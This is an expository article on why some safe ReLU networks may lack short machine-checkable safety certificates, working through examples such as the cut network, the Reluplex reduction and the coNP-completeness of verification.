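# Limits on the size of proofs that a neural network is safe

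## Networks, safety properties and certificates

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process sets. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove facts about such a function for every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A certificate is a proof of this kind in a form that a simple program can check. Some networks have certificates only a few lines long. For others, complexity theorists have good reason to believe that no certificate of manageable length exists, and they have proved this for certain methods of proof.

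Most of the theory concerns ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks, which pass a list of numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant to get a sum z, and outputs max(0, z). A unit is active when z ≥ 0 and inactive when z ≤ 0. The last layer usually outputs z itself, without taking the maximum.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units:

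a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), with output y = 2b − a.

The input (1, −1) gives a = 1 and b = 0, so y = −1. Once we fix which units are active, each "max" becomes either 0 or the sum inside it, and the output is a linear function of the input. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the sum inside a is never negative, so only b can switch between active and inactive. The output is x₂ − 4x₁ where x₂ ≥ x₁, and −2x₁ − x₂ everywhere else. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and its largest value on this square is 1, at the input (0, 1).

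A safety property consists of an input region, here the square, and a set of permitted outputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form: if x lies in the region, then f(x) lies in the permitted set. Desmartin and colleagues use the property that y never lands between 4 and 5, which is true. The claim that y never exceeds 0.5 is false, and the input (0, 1) is a counterexample. A counterexample is an input in the region whose output falls outside the permitted set.

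Real specifications have much the same form, with more variables. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes one for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, the two velocities, two angles and the previous action. It scores each possible manoeuvre, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property is meant to prevent the system from overreacting to a slow, distant intruder. It requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own velocity is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60.

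Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at an image it classifies correctly if small changes to the image never change the class. For example, the image might be a handwritten 7 made of 784 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, where each pixel may change by up to 0.1. The allowed images form a box in 784 dimensions, and testing its corners alone would take 2^784 runs, a number with more than 230 digits.

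Neither property guarantees that the network's answers are correct. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "a picture of a 7", so nobody can prove that a network recognises sevens. Albarghouthi is among those who think choosing what to prove is harder than proving it. A certificate covers only the stated property on the stated region.

### Certificates, checkers and proof systems

A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it. Showing that no counterexample exists takes a different kind of evidence, as the small network above illustrates. If its output reached 4 somewhere on the square, then b ≤ 1 (because x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 0), −a ≤ 0, and a − 2b ≤ −4 would all hold. Multiplying these inequalities by 2, 1 and 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false. So the output never reaches 4 on the square, and the multipliers (2, 1, 1) are the main part of a certificate of this.

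Farkas's lemma guarantees that a list of multipliers like this exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a ten-line checker for such lists. It accepts a list exactly when no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the remaining constant is below zero. The paper also proves that with d variables the list never needs more than d + 1 nonzero entries. Proof length is therefore no obstacle for purely linear questions, but it becomes one when the network has units that can switch.

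A certificate is a finite object that a checker accepts only if the safety property holds. A proof system consists of a polynomial-time checker and the certificates it accepts. Polynomial time means that the checker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the combined length of the claim and the certificate. The system is sound if it accepts only true claims, and complete if every true claim has a certificate. Proof size is the length of the shortest certificate for a claim in a given proof system, measured as a function of the network's size, which includes the digits of its weights.

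Verifiers, the programs that search for proofs and counterexamples, are also called sound or complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a sound verifier as one that answers "true" only when the property is true, and a complete verifier as one that answers "true" whenever the property is true. Either is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples for a minute and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, because a safe network has none, but it may also answer "true" for an unsafe network.

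These definitions involve three quantities that are easy to confuse: the time needed to find a certificate, its length, and the time needed to check it. A checker has to read the certificate, so a very long one is slow to check. A short certificate can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess but quick to try. For verification, the most important relationship is that certificate length can set a minimum on search time. If a written record of a verifier's run amounts to a proof in some system, the run cannot be shorter than the shortest proof in that system, whatever search method the verifier uses.

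Proof size also depends on the rules of the proof system. A claim that needs an enormous proof under one set of rules may have a short proof under a less restrictive set. A lower bound for one system therefore limits verifiers that work within that system, but not necessarily those that use other rules.

### Why a verdict needs evidence

Verifiers are large programs, and their results are sometimes wrong. At the field's annual competition in 2023, the verifier Marabou reported every instance of one benchmark as safe. No other entrant could produce a counterexample to refute these results, but they later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

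*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives that episode as part of the reason for planting counterexamples on purpose. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to be robust almost everywhere and wrong at chosen points, and kept the 206 planted points that strong automated attacks failed to find. Any verifier that declares one of these instances safe has a bug, and three verifiers did so. On one network with an averaging layer, two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, declared all nine planted instances safe when they split their search by unit activations. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a shared software library, which silently assumed that the averaging window moves by exactly its own width at each step. The library's developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou failed on two other kinds of network, for reasons that remain unknown. No verifier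 made a false claim on most of the 26 networks. This suggests that these tools are usually right, but that their results alone are not enough to establish that a network is safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the competition has since adopted the benchmark.

Rounding is another source of error, because computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding errors let an attacker search systematically for inputs that refute a verifier's robustness claims.

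One remedy would be to prove the verifier itself correct, but Desmartin and colleagues consider that close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a complex library running on several platforms. The alternative is to have the verifier produce a certificate each time and to trust only the checker. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) did this for Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Its proofs divide the problem into cases, and each final case, or leaf, has its own list of multipliers. In tests on 45 collision avoidance networks with four properties each, Marabou found no counterexample in 113 of the 180 problems, and the proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 of the problems. A slower solver with exact arithmetic then confirmed all 77 cases, each in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were correct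 even though some of the proofs were not. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took far less time than the original search.

Isac and colleagues wrote their first checker in C++, and it was still subject to rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues rebuilt it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. They proved its core correct, including the step that relies on Farkas's lemma, but they have not yet proved the whole checker correct, and it is slower than the C++ version. In *TorchLean* (2026), outside solvers that need not be trusted likewise produce the certificates, and the proof assistant Lean checks them. Proof length is already a practical nuisance. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes verifiers that store many intermediate results the final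 proof never uses, and identifies this overhead as a limit on where proof-producing verifiers can be used.

Even a correct certificate applies to the network as a function on exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so its output can depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give an example in double-precision arithmetic with rounding downwards, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, computed from left to right, comes to 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. They built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and every verifier they tested missed it. The theory of proof size also mostly deals with the exact network, so its short certificates have the same limitation.

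### Complexity classes, by the evidence for "yes"

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes, and a convenient way to distinguish them is by the evidence that can support a "yes" answer.

**P** contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without being given any evidence. One such question is whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

**NP** contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" both mean polynomial in the size of the question. The question "Does this ReLU network have a counterexample?" is in NP, and the counterexample is the evidence.

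**coNP** is the class of yes/no problems whose "no" answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly. "Is this network safe?" is in coNP because a counterexample proves a "no" answer. Isac and colleagues point out that asking whether the "yes" answers also always have short evidence is equivalent to asking whether NP = coNP, which is an open problem.

**The second level of the polynomial hierarchy**, Σ₂, contains questions of the form "is there an object that works against every challenge?" The object is the evidence for a "yes" answer, but checking that it works is itself a coNP question. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) places a form of backdoor detection at this level, which asks whether there is a trigger pattern that makes the network misbehave on all the inputs in question. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" moves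 a question up one level.

**PSPACE** contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Evidence for a "yes" answer resembles a winning strategy in a board game, with a reply to every opposing move, and may be exponentially long when written out.

**NEXP** contains the questions whose "yes" answers have evidence of up to exponential length, which a program can check in exponential time.

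A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside Σ₂, and the chain continues through PSPACE to NEXP. Little is known about which of these classes are strictly larger than the ones they contain. NEXP is provably larger than NP, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE, although almost every specialist expects it to. Many limits on certificates therefore hold only under a condition, such as "unless NP = coNP", while others need no assumption.

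### One network and a growing family

All these classes describe infinite families of questions, in which the networks grow without limit, and are defined by the worst case at each size. A single network with a bounded input region, by contrast, always has either a counterexample or a finite proof of safety.

A network with N ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive units. As Gokavarapu explains, the inputs that produce a given pattern form a flat-sided region, or piece, on which the network is linear. If no piece contains a counterexample, Farkas's lemma gives a list of multipliers for each piece, and these lists together form a certificate. For the two-unit network and the claim y ≤ 1, two pieces suffice because x₂ − 4x₁ is at most 1 on the square, and −2x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. With 300 units, a certificate of this kind still exists, but it could require about 10^90 lists,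 too many to write down.

The proof size of a single claim means little unless the proof system is fixed first, because for any true claim there is a sound checker that takes that claim as an axiom and accepts a one-symbol certificate. Proof size becomes meaningful when we use one checker for a whole family of claims and measure how its shortest certificates grow across the family.

Growth rates can also be a poor guide to proof length at a fixed size. At N = 300, an exponential length of 1.01^N is about 20, while a polynomial length of N^10 exceeds 10^24. Worst cases may also be rare, since a few difficult networks at each size are enough to make a problem hard for its class. Wurm notes that even a Σ₂-complete problem may have easy instances. The collision avoidance networks have 300 ReLU units each, and the proofs that Isac and colleagues collected for them averaged about 13,000 leaves.

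## Why a safe network may have no short proof

One bad input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but a proof of safety has to cover every input in the region, and a box contains infinitely many. A short proof can sometimes cover them all, as the multipliers (2, 1, 1) did for the two-unit network. But if NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no proof system has short proofs for all safe networks, because deciding safety is coNP-complete.

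### Short evidence that a network is unsafe

The simplest argument that deciding safety is in coNP uses a counterexample as the evidence for a "no" answer. This argument is incomplete because inputs are real numbers, and a network's only counterexamples might take an enormous number of digits to write down.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) avoids the problem by using the activation pattern as evidence, with one bit for each ReLU unit. Once we fix the pattern, an active unit adds the conditions z ≥ 0 and output = z, and an inactive unit adds z ≤ 0 and output = 0. These conditions and the inequalities for the input region and the forbidden outputs form a linear program, which is a system of linear inequalities with a linear quantity to maximise. Its size is proportional to that of the network, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

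In the two-unit network, the pattern "both units active" is the evidence that the claim "y never exceeds 0.5" is false. When both units are active, y equals x₂ − 4x₁, and the linear program has a maximum of 1 at (0, 1). If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length in digits is polynomial in the size of the program, so every unsafe network has a counterexample of manageable length.

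Checking a single pattern gives much weaker evidence for safety. If its linear program has no solution, the corresponding piece of the network contains no counterexample, but up to 2^N − 1 other patterns remain to be checked.

### The cut network

A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size greater than k is NP-complete.

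The cut network turns this into a question about safety. It has one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each vertex, and its output is

f(x) = the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges {i, j}.

Each term takes two ReLU units, because |x_i − x_j| = max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i). A graph with n vertices and m edges therefore gives a network with n inputs, one layer of 2m ReLU units and a single output.

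The largest output on the cube [0,1]^n equals the size of the largest cut. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short proof. If all inputs but one are fixed, the output is a sum of absolute values as a function of the remaining input, so it is convex. A convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint, so we can move that input to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. Doing this for each input in turn leads to a corner of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1. At a corner, an edge contributes 1 if its ends have different values and 0 otherwise, so the output is the size of the cut between the zeros and the ones. Every cut also corresponds to a corner.

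The triangle is the smallest interesting case. It has three vertices and three edges, and its network has six ReLU units:

f(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|.

At the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the output is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.4. Moving x₁ to 0 raises it to 1.8, and then moving x₃ to 1 raises it to 2. Moving x₂ to either end leaves it at 2. Of the eight corners, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) give 0 and the other six give 2. So "the output is at most 2" is true, and (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample to "the output is at most 1".

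In general, "the output is at most k" holds exactly when no cut has more than k edges. The complement of any coNP problem is in NP, so we can translate it into the question of whether a particular graph has a cut with more than k edges. The answer to the original problem is "yes" exactly when the cut network of that graph is safe. This translation takes polynomial time, which completes the proof that deciding safety is coNP-complete.

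Some cut networks have short certificates. If the vertices split into two groups so that every edge runs between them, the largest cut has m edges, and the bound |x_i − x_j| ≤ 1 for each edge proves that the output never exceeds m. If the edges form separate triangles, each triangle contributes at most 2, and adding these bounds gives the exact maximum. For other graphs, local bounds like these add up to more than the size of the largest cut, and the proof has to close the gap in some other way. Checking every cut is infeasible even for 100 vertices, which have about 6 × 10^29 cuts.

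*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses a version in which each edge has a weight, possibly negative. The output is then no longer convex, so the proof needs a different argument. When the inputs are sorted by size, each gap between neighbouring values defines a cut between the vertices below it and those above it. The output is the sum, over all gaps, of the gap's width times the total weight of its cut. For the triangle at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the gaps are 0.3 and 0.4 and both cuts have weight 2, which again gives 1.4. If the output is positive anywhere, some cut must have positive weight, and deciding whether such a cut exists is NP-complete. Scaling an input up or down never changes the sign of the output, so if counterexamples exist, some are arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues conclude that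 verification is coNP-hard for any fixed input region that contains even a tiny ball. Choosing a simpler or smaller region therefore does not remove the difficulty, which comes from the network.

### The first proof and its repair

The original proof starts from logic. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier of that name and claimed in an appendix that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete. To argue that the problem is in NP, they used the counterexample as evidence but did not bound its number of digits.

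The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause is an "or" of three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. These clause values add up to the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause.

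Network inputs can also lie strictly between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added a test for each input, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is very small. They claimed that the result is between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that this is wrong, because at x = 2ε the test gives 0, which is in the permitted range. The error breaks the reduction. If every input is ½, all the tests give 0, every literal has the value ½, and every clause sums to 1.5 and outputs 1. Every formula then appears satisfiable, even one that no assignment satisfies.

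Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1 and is again built from two ReLU units. They never doubted the result itself. They note that a later version of the Reluplex paper repairs the reduction differently but still does not bound the number of digits in the counterexample.

### From a hard question to long certificates

A coNP-complete problem is hard to decide, but this alone does not establish how long its proofs must be. Cook and Reckhow (1979) made the connection in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*. They studied tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true under every assignment. They defined a proof system as a polynomial-time function that maps each string to the tautology that the string proves, and required that every tautology have at least one proof. The survey *Complexity of Propositional Proofs*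 gives the equivalent definition in terms of a checker.

For networks, their theorem becomes: some proof system gives every safe network a certificate of polynomial size if and only if NP = coNP.

Suppose first that NP = coNP. The question "is this network safe?" is in coNP, so it is also in NP. Every "yes" answer therefore has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. That program is the required proof system, and the evidence it accepts is the proof.

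Suppose that such a proof system exists, and take any problem in coNP. We can translate each instance into a network, for example a cut network, that is safe exactly when the answer is "yes". The network's certificate is then short evidence for that answer, and a program can check it by repeating the translation and running the certificate checker. So every problem in coNP is also in NP. Conversely, the opposite of any NP problem is in coNP and hence in NP, so the original problem is in coNP. The two classes are therefore equal.

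If NP ≠ coNP, then for every proof system and every polynomial, there are safe networks whose shortest certificates are longer than that polynomial in the size of the network. This includes proof systems that nobody has invented yet, and very general ones such as formal proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A program can check such a proof line by line in polynomial time, so the theorem applies to set theory as long as set theory proves no false claims about networks. Using set theory instead of specialised verification rules would shorten many proofs, but some would still exceed any given polynomial bound.

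The theorem concerns only the length of certificates, not the difficulty of finding them. Cook and Reckhow observe that if P = NP, an algorithm could decide in time polynomial in n whether a statement of set theory has a proof of length at most n. Every safe network would then have a short certificate that is easy to find. If NP = coNP but P ≠ NP, every safe network would still have a short certificate, but no polynomial-time method could find one in every case, because such a method would decide safety in polynomial time.

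A safety margin does not guarantee a short proof either. Soltanalian notes that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs whose largest cut has at least k edges from graphs whose largest cut is smaller than k by some fixed percentage, a standard result of Håstad from 2001. By the same argument as before, if NP ≠ coNP, some cut networks stay below k by that percentage everywhere on the cube but have no short proof that they stay below k.

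### Why nobody has an unconditional bound

Verification is coNP-complete, and some proof system gives every safe network a short certificate if and only if NP = coNP. Both results are theorems, but whether NP and coNP differ is an open question. Proving that every proof system needs long certificates for some safe networks would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP. It would also prove P ≠ NP, another open problem, because P = NP would make NP and coNP equal.

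A family of safe networks can be hard for every proof system only if no polynomial-time program can recognise its members. If such a program existed, a new checker could run it first and accept every member with an empty certificate. The checker would still be sound because every member is safe.

Researchers have instead proved bounds for one system at a time. Cook and Reckhow compared systems by asking whether a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every proof in the first into a proof of the same claim in the second. If one can, any lower bound on proof size in the second system also holds, up to a polynomial, for the first. They showed that the standard textbook systems for propositional logic, known as Frege systems, can all be translated into one another in this way when they use the same logical connectives. They conjectured that no conventional system has polynomial-size proofs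 for all tautologies, but could cite proofs of this only for more restricted systems.

Their paper also shows how much the rules matter, using the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. In *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, Krajíček (2019) calls the formal version of this principle the prime example of a tautology that is hard to prove in weaker systems. Cook and Reckhow used it to show how a system that allows abbreviations for long formulas can avoid exponential growth in proof length.

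### A stronger conjecture and its refutation

NP ≠ coNP would rule out polynomial-size certificates, but it would not establish how much longer they have to be. In *Nondeterministic extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and consequences for non-reducibility*, Carmosino, Gao and colleagues (2015) proposed a conjecture that would, the Nondeterministic Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (NSETH). It concerns formulas like those in 3-SAT, but with up to w literals per clause. NSETH states that for every ε > 0 there is a w for which no nondeterministic algorithm can confirm in time 2^((1−ε)n) that a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable. A nondeterministic algorithm may guess a proof and then check it, so the time limit covers both writing down the proof and checking it.

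The conjecture carries over to networks with n inputs by way of another construction from Sälzer and Lange. They gave it for three literals, but it works for any fixed width. The output is

the sum of |x_i − ½| over all inputs, minus the sum of max(0, 1 − (total value of the literals)) over all clauses.

On the cube, the first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only at corners. The second sum is zero at a corner only if every clause contains a true literal. So the output stays below n/2 everywhere exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If NSETH is true, some of these networks need certificates of nearly 2^n symbols, provided the checker's running time is roughly proportional to the certificate's length. A slower checker weakens this bound. If checking takes time proportional to the square of the length, the bound falls to about 2^(n/2) symbols.

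Carmosino and colleagues gave two reasons to think NSETH plausible. No known proof system did significantly better than exponential size for wide clauses, and they showed that refuting the conjecture would yield new lower bounds on circuit size, which are notoriously hard to prove. They also saw reason for caution about related conjectures. Ryan Williams had shown that proofs of about 2^(n/2) symbols are enough if the checker may use random numbers and accept a small chance of error, even for the harder task of counting a formula's satisfying assignments. In March 2026, *Transversal Rank, Conformality and Enumeration* still treated NSETH as open but described it as a very strong assumption and "not entirely plausible".

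That October, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that count the satisfying assignments of a formula in time 2^(o(n)) for every fixed clause width, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). Here o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites OpenAI's preprint, dated 25 October, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*. The algorithms refute both this hypothesis (ETH), which says that 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, and its strong version (SETH), which says that the time approaches 2^n as clauses get wider.

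NSETH is also false. An algorithm that makes no guesses is a special case of one that may guess, and if it counts zero satisfying assignments, the record of its run proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. The networks above therefore have certificates of size 2^(o(n)), and the bound of nearly 2^n no longer holds. Results that assumed ETH are no longer supported either. One is a bound by Froese and colleagues on the time needed to decide whether a ReLU layer ever maps two inputs to the same output. Their coNP-completeness results still hold because they do not depend on ETH.

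The new algorithms are still very far from polynomial. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives an algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables and proportionally many clauses that runs in time 2^(O(n/√log n)). For a million variables, ignoring the unknown constant, this reduces the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 220,000. The paper extends the saving to every problem in NP. If a program can check the evidence in t steps, a deterministic algorithm can decide the problem in time 2^(O(t log log t/√log t)). Every safe network therefore has a certificate of about that size, where t is the time needed to check a counterexample. However, t counts every arithmetic step in running the network and is usually much larger than the number N of ReLU units, so a list of up to 2^N cases may still be shorter.

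None of this decides whether NP = coNP, so the case against polynomial-size certificates is as strong as the belief that the two classes differ. Exponential lower bounds for particular proof systems also still hold. One such system is resolution, which combines two clauses into a new one by cancelling a variable that appears in one and is negated in the other. Carmosino and colleagues report that two restricted forms of resolution provably need proofs of nearly 2^n steps for some formulas with wide clauses. One form must derive a clause again for each use, and the other may not cancel the same variable twice along any line of reasoning.

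## Whether small, simple or random networks are easier

The proof that deciding safety is coNP-complete uses networks that encode graphs and formulas. Nobody trains such networks for a practical purpose, so theorists have studied whether verification is easier for networks with few layers, few inputs, few units per layer or random noise in the weights. None of these restrictions makes verification easy by itself. Few inputs and few layers together guarantee certificates of polynomial size, but the polynomial is often too large to be useful.

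### One hidden layer

Verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. The cut network has one hidden layer and one output, each of its units takes only two inputs, and every weight is 1 or −1. Among earlier hardness proofs, the Reluplex reduction used one hidden layer but more outputs than inputs, while *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) needed only one output but an unlimited number of layers. In 2024, Froese and colleagues used the weighted version of the cut network to prove hardness with both one hidden layer and one output.

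### Few inputs

Each unit in the first layer has a boundary where its sum z equals 0. The boundary is a line if the network has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in general. In a network with one hidden layer, these boundaries separate the pieces. With N units and d inputs, the number of pieces is at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d),

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N. For fixed d, this sum grows like N^d. A layer of 300 units makes at most 45,151 pieces if there are two inputs and about 2 × 10^10 if there are five, compared with 2 × 10^90 patterns of active and inactive units.

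The triangle network has three inputs and six units, so the formula gives a maximum of 42 pieces. The network has only six, one for each way of ordering the inputs by size, because several units share a boundary and all the boundaries meet along the line x₁ = x₂ = x₃. Where x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃, the output is 2(x₃ − x₁), which is at most 2 on the cube. The same argument applies to the other five pieces with the inputs renamed, so six short lists of multipliers certify that the output never exceeds 2 on the cube.

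A checker must also confirm that such a list leaves out no piece. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm that finds all the pieces and solves a linear program for each output constraint on each piece, in polynomial time for fixed d. The checker can therefore generate the whole list itself, without a certificate. This helps only when d is small. For a 784-pixel image and a layer of at most 784 units, the sum equals 2^N, so the bound is no improvement.

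The paper proves a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute maxima of minima of linear functions. But a lattice network may need exponentially more units than a deep network that computes the same function. Rewriting a network in an easily verified form can therefore replace a large proof with a large network.

Each added layer can divide every existing piece again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer. For d inputs and L hidden layers of n units, it takes about n^(Ld) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. The collision avoidance networks have only five inputs, but their 300 units form six layers of 50, and multiplying the layers' bounds gives an upper limit of about 10^38 pieces.

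The 2025 paper gives strong evidence that no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2^d times a fixed polynomial, even for networks with one hidden layer. Its proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The corresponding network has only k inputs, each encoding a choice of vertex. The construction numbers the vertices so that no two pairs have the same sum, which lets the sum of two inputs identify a pair of vertices. The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the required vertices exist, and at least 1 lower if they do not.

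An algorithm for networks with d outside the exponent would therefore give an algorithm for this graph problem with k outside the exponent. Specialists think no such algorithm exists, an assumption they write as FPT ≠ W[1]. The paper also used ETH to derive sharper bounds on running time, which imply that listing all the pieces is essentially optimal. ETH has since been refuted, so those bounds are no longer supported, but the refutation does not settle whether FPT = W[1]. Both kinds of bound apply to the time needed to decide safety, not directly to the length of certificates.

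The difficulty of checking some other properties depends less heavily on d. Froese and colleagues (2024) show how to decide whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Their search branches over at most d + 1 units at each step and goes at most d levels deep. With five input dimensions, the search tree has at most about 7,800 nodes, however many units the layer has. If the search finds no such pair, the tree is a certificate that none exists.

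### One input and many layers

A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify if it has many layers. In October 2026, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units in each layer.

The proof stores an assignment of true and false values as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so a ReLU network can change its output gradually in the gap between them. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network's output cannot jump.

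Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode an assignment, so the network must reject them. Bournez and colleagues do this with a block only two units wide, repeated n times for n variables. The result is zero only very close to the 2^n valid codes. Later layers extract the digits one by one and evaluate the clauses, while one unit in each layer carries the error from the first stage to the end.

Networks with one unit per layer are easy to verify because their output has few pieces and only ever rises or only ever falls as the input grows. Whether networks with two or three units per layer are also easy to verify is an open question when the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

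These constructions need very precise inputs. Neighbouring codes can be as close as 2 × 4^(−n), so encoding an assignment to n variables takes about 2n binary digits. A deployed network with a single 32-bit input has at most 2^32 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and a program can try them all.

### Approximate bounds

A verifier does not always need the exact answer. For robustness, it is useful to know a distance within which no change to the input alters the class, even if the true distance is somewhat larger. Weng and colleagues measured distance as the total size of the changes to all the inputs. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the true distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n units. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2. Their own fast algorithms did much better in experiments, usually giving bounds within a factor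 of 2 or 3 of the exact distance on networks small enough for Reluplex to find it.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved a stronger result for the largest output in 2025, showing that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard. The weighted cut network is a simple example. Its output is 0 when all the inputs are equal, so its maximum is never negative, and deciding whether the maximum is positive is NP-complete. An estimate within even a factor of a million of the maximum must be 0 when the maximum is 0 and positive otherwise, so finding one would decide whether the maximum is positive.

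The argument also applies to certificates. Suppose some proof system had, for every network, a short proof of an upper bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum. Whenever the maximum was 0, the bound would also have to be 0. Every safe network of this kind would then have a short certificate, so NP would equal coNP.

### Noise in the weights

The difficulty of verifying a network might depend on exact coincidences among its weights, which small random changes would destroy. Computer scientists test ideas like this with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the problem, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and the analyst averages the running time over the noise. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice although its worst cases are slow. Soltanalian showed in July 2026 that, under a standard assumption, exact ReLU verification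 has no similar guarantee of being fast on average under such noise.

The proof starts from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and uses four ReLU units for each clause. Three of them compute max(0, q − ½), one for the value q of each literal, and have output weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − 1/3) and has output weight −1. At a corner of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1, the first three units of a clause with t true literals contribute t/3 in total. If t is at least 1, the fourth unit subtracts (t − 1)/3, leaving 1/3. If t is 0, the clause contributes 0. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum is one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy.

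The next step creates a margin between the maximum and the safety threshold. A theorem of Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum is m/3 for the first kind and at most 3m/10 for the second. Soltanalian puts the threshold halfway between these values, at 19m/60, so the maximum differs from the threshold by at least m/60 for both kinds.

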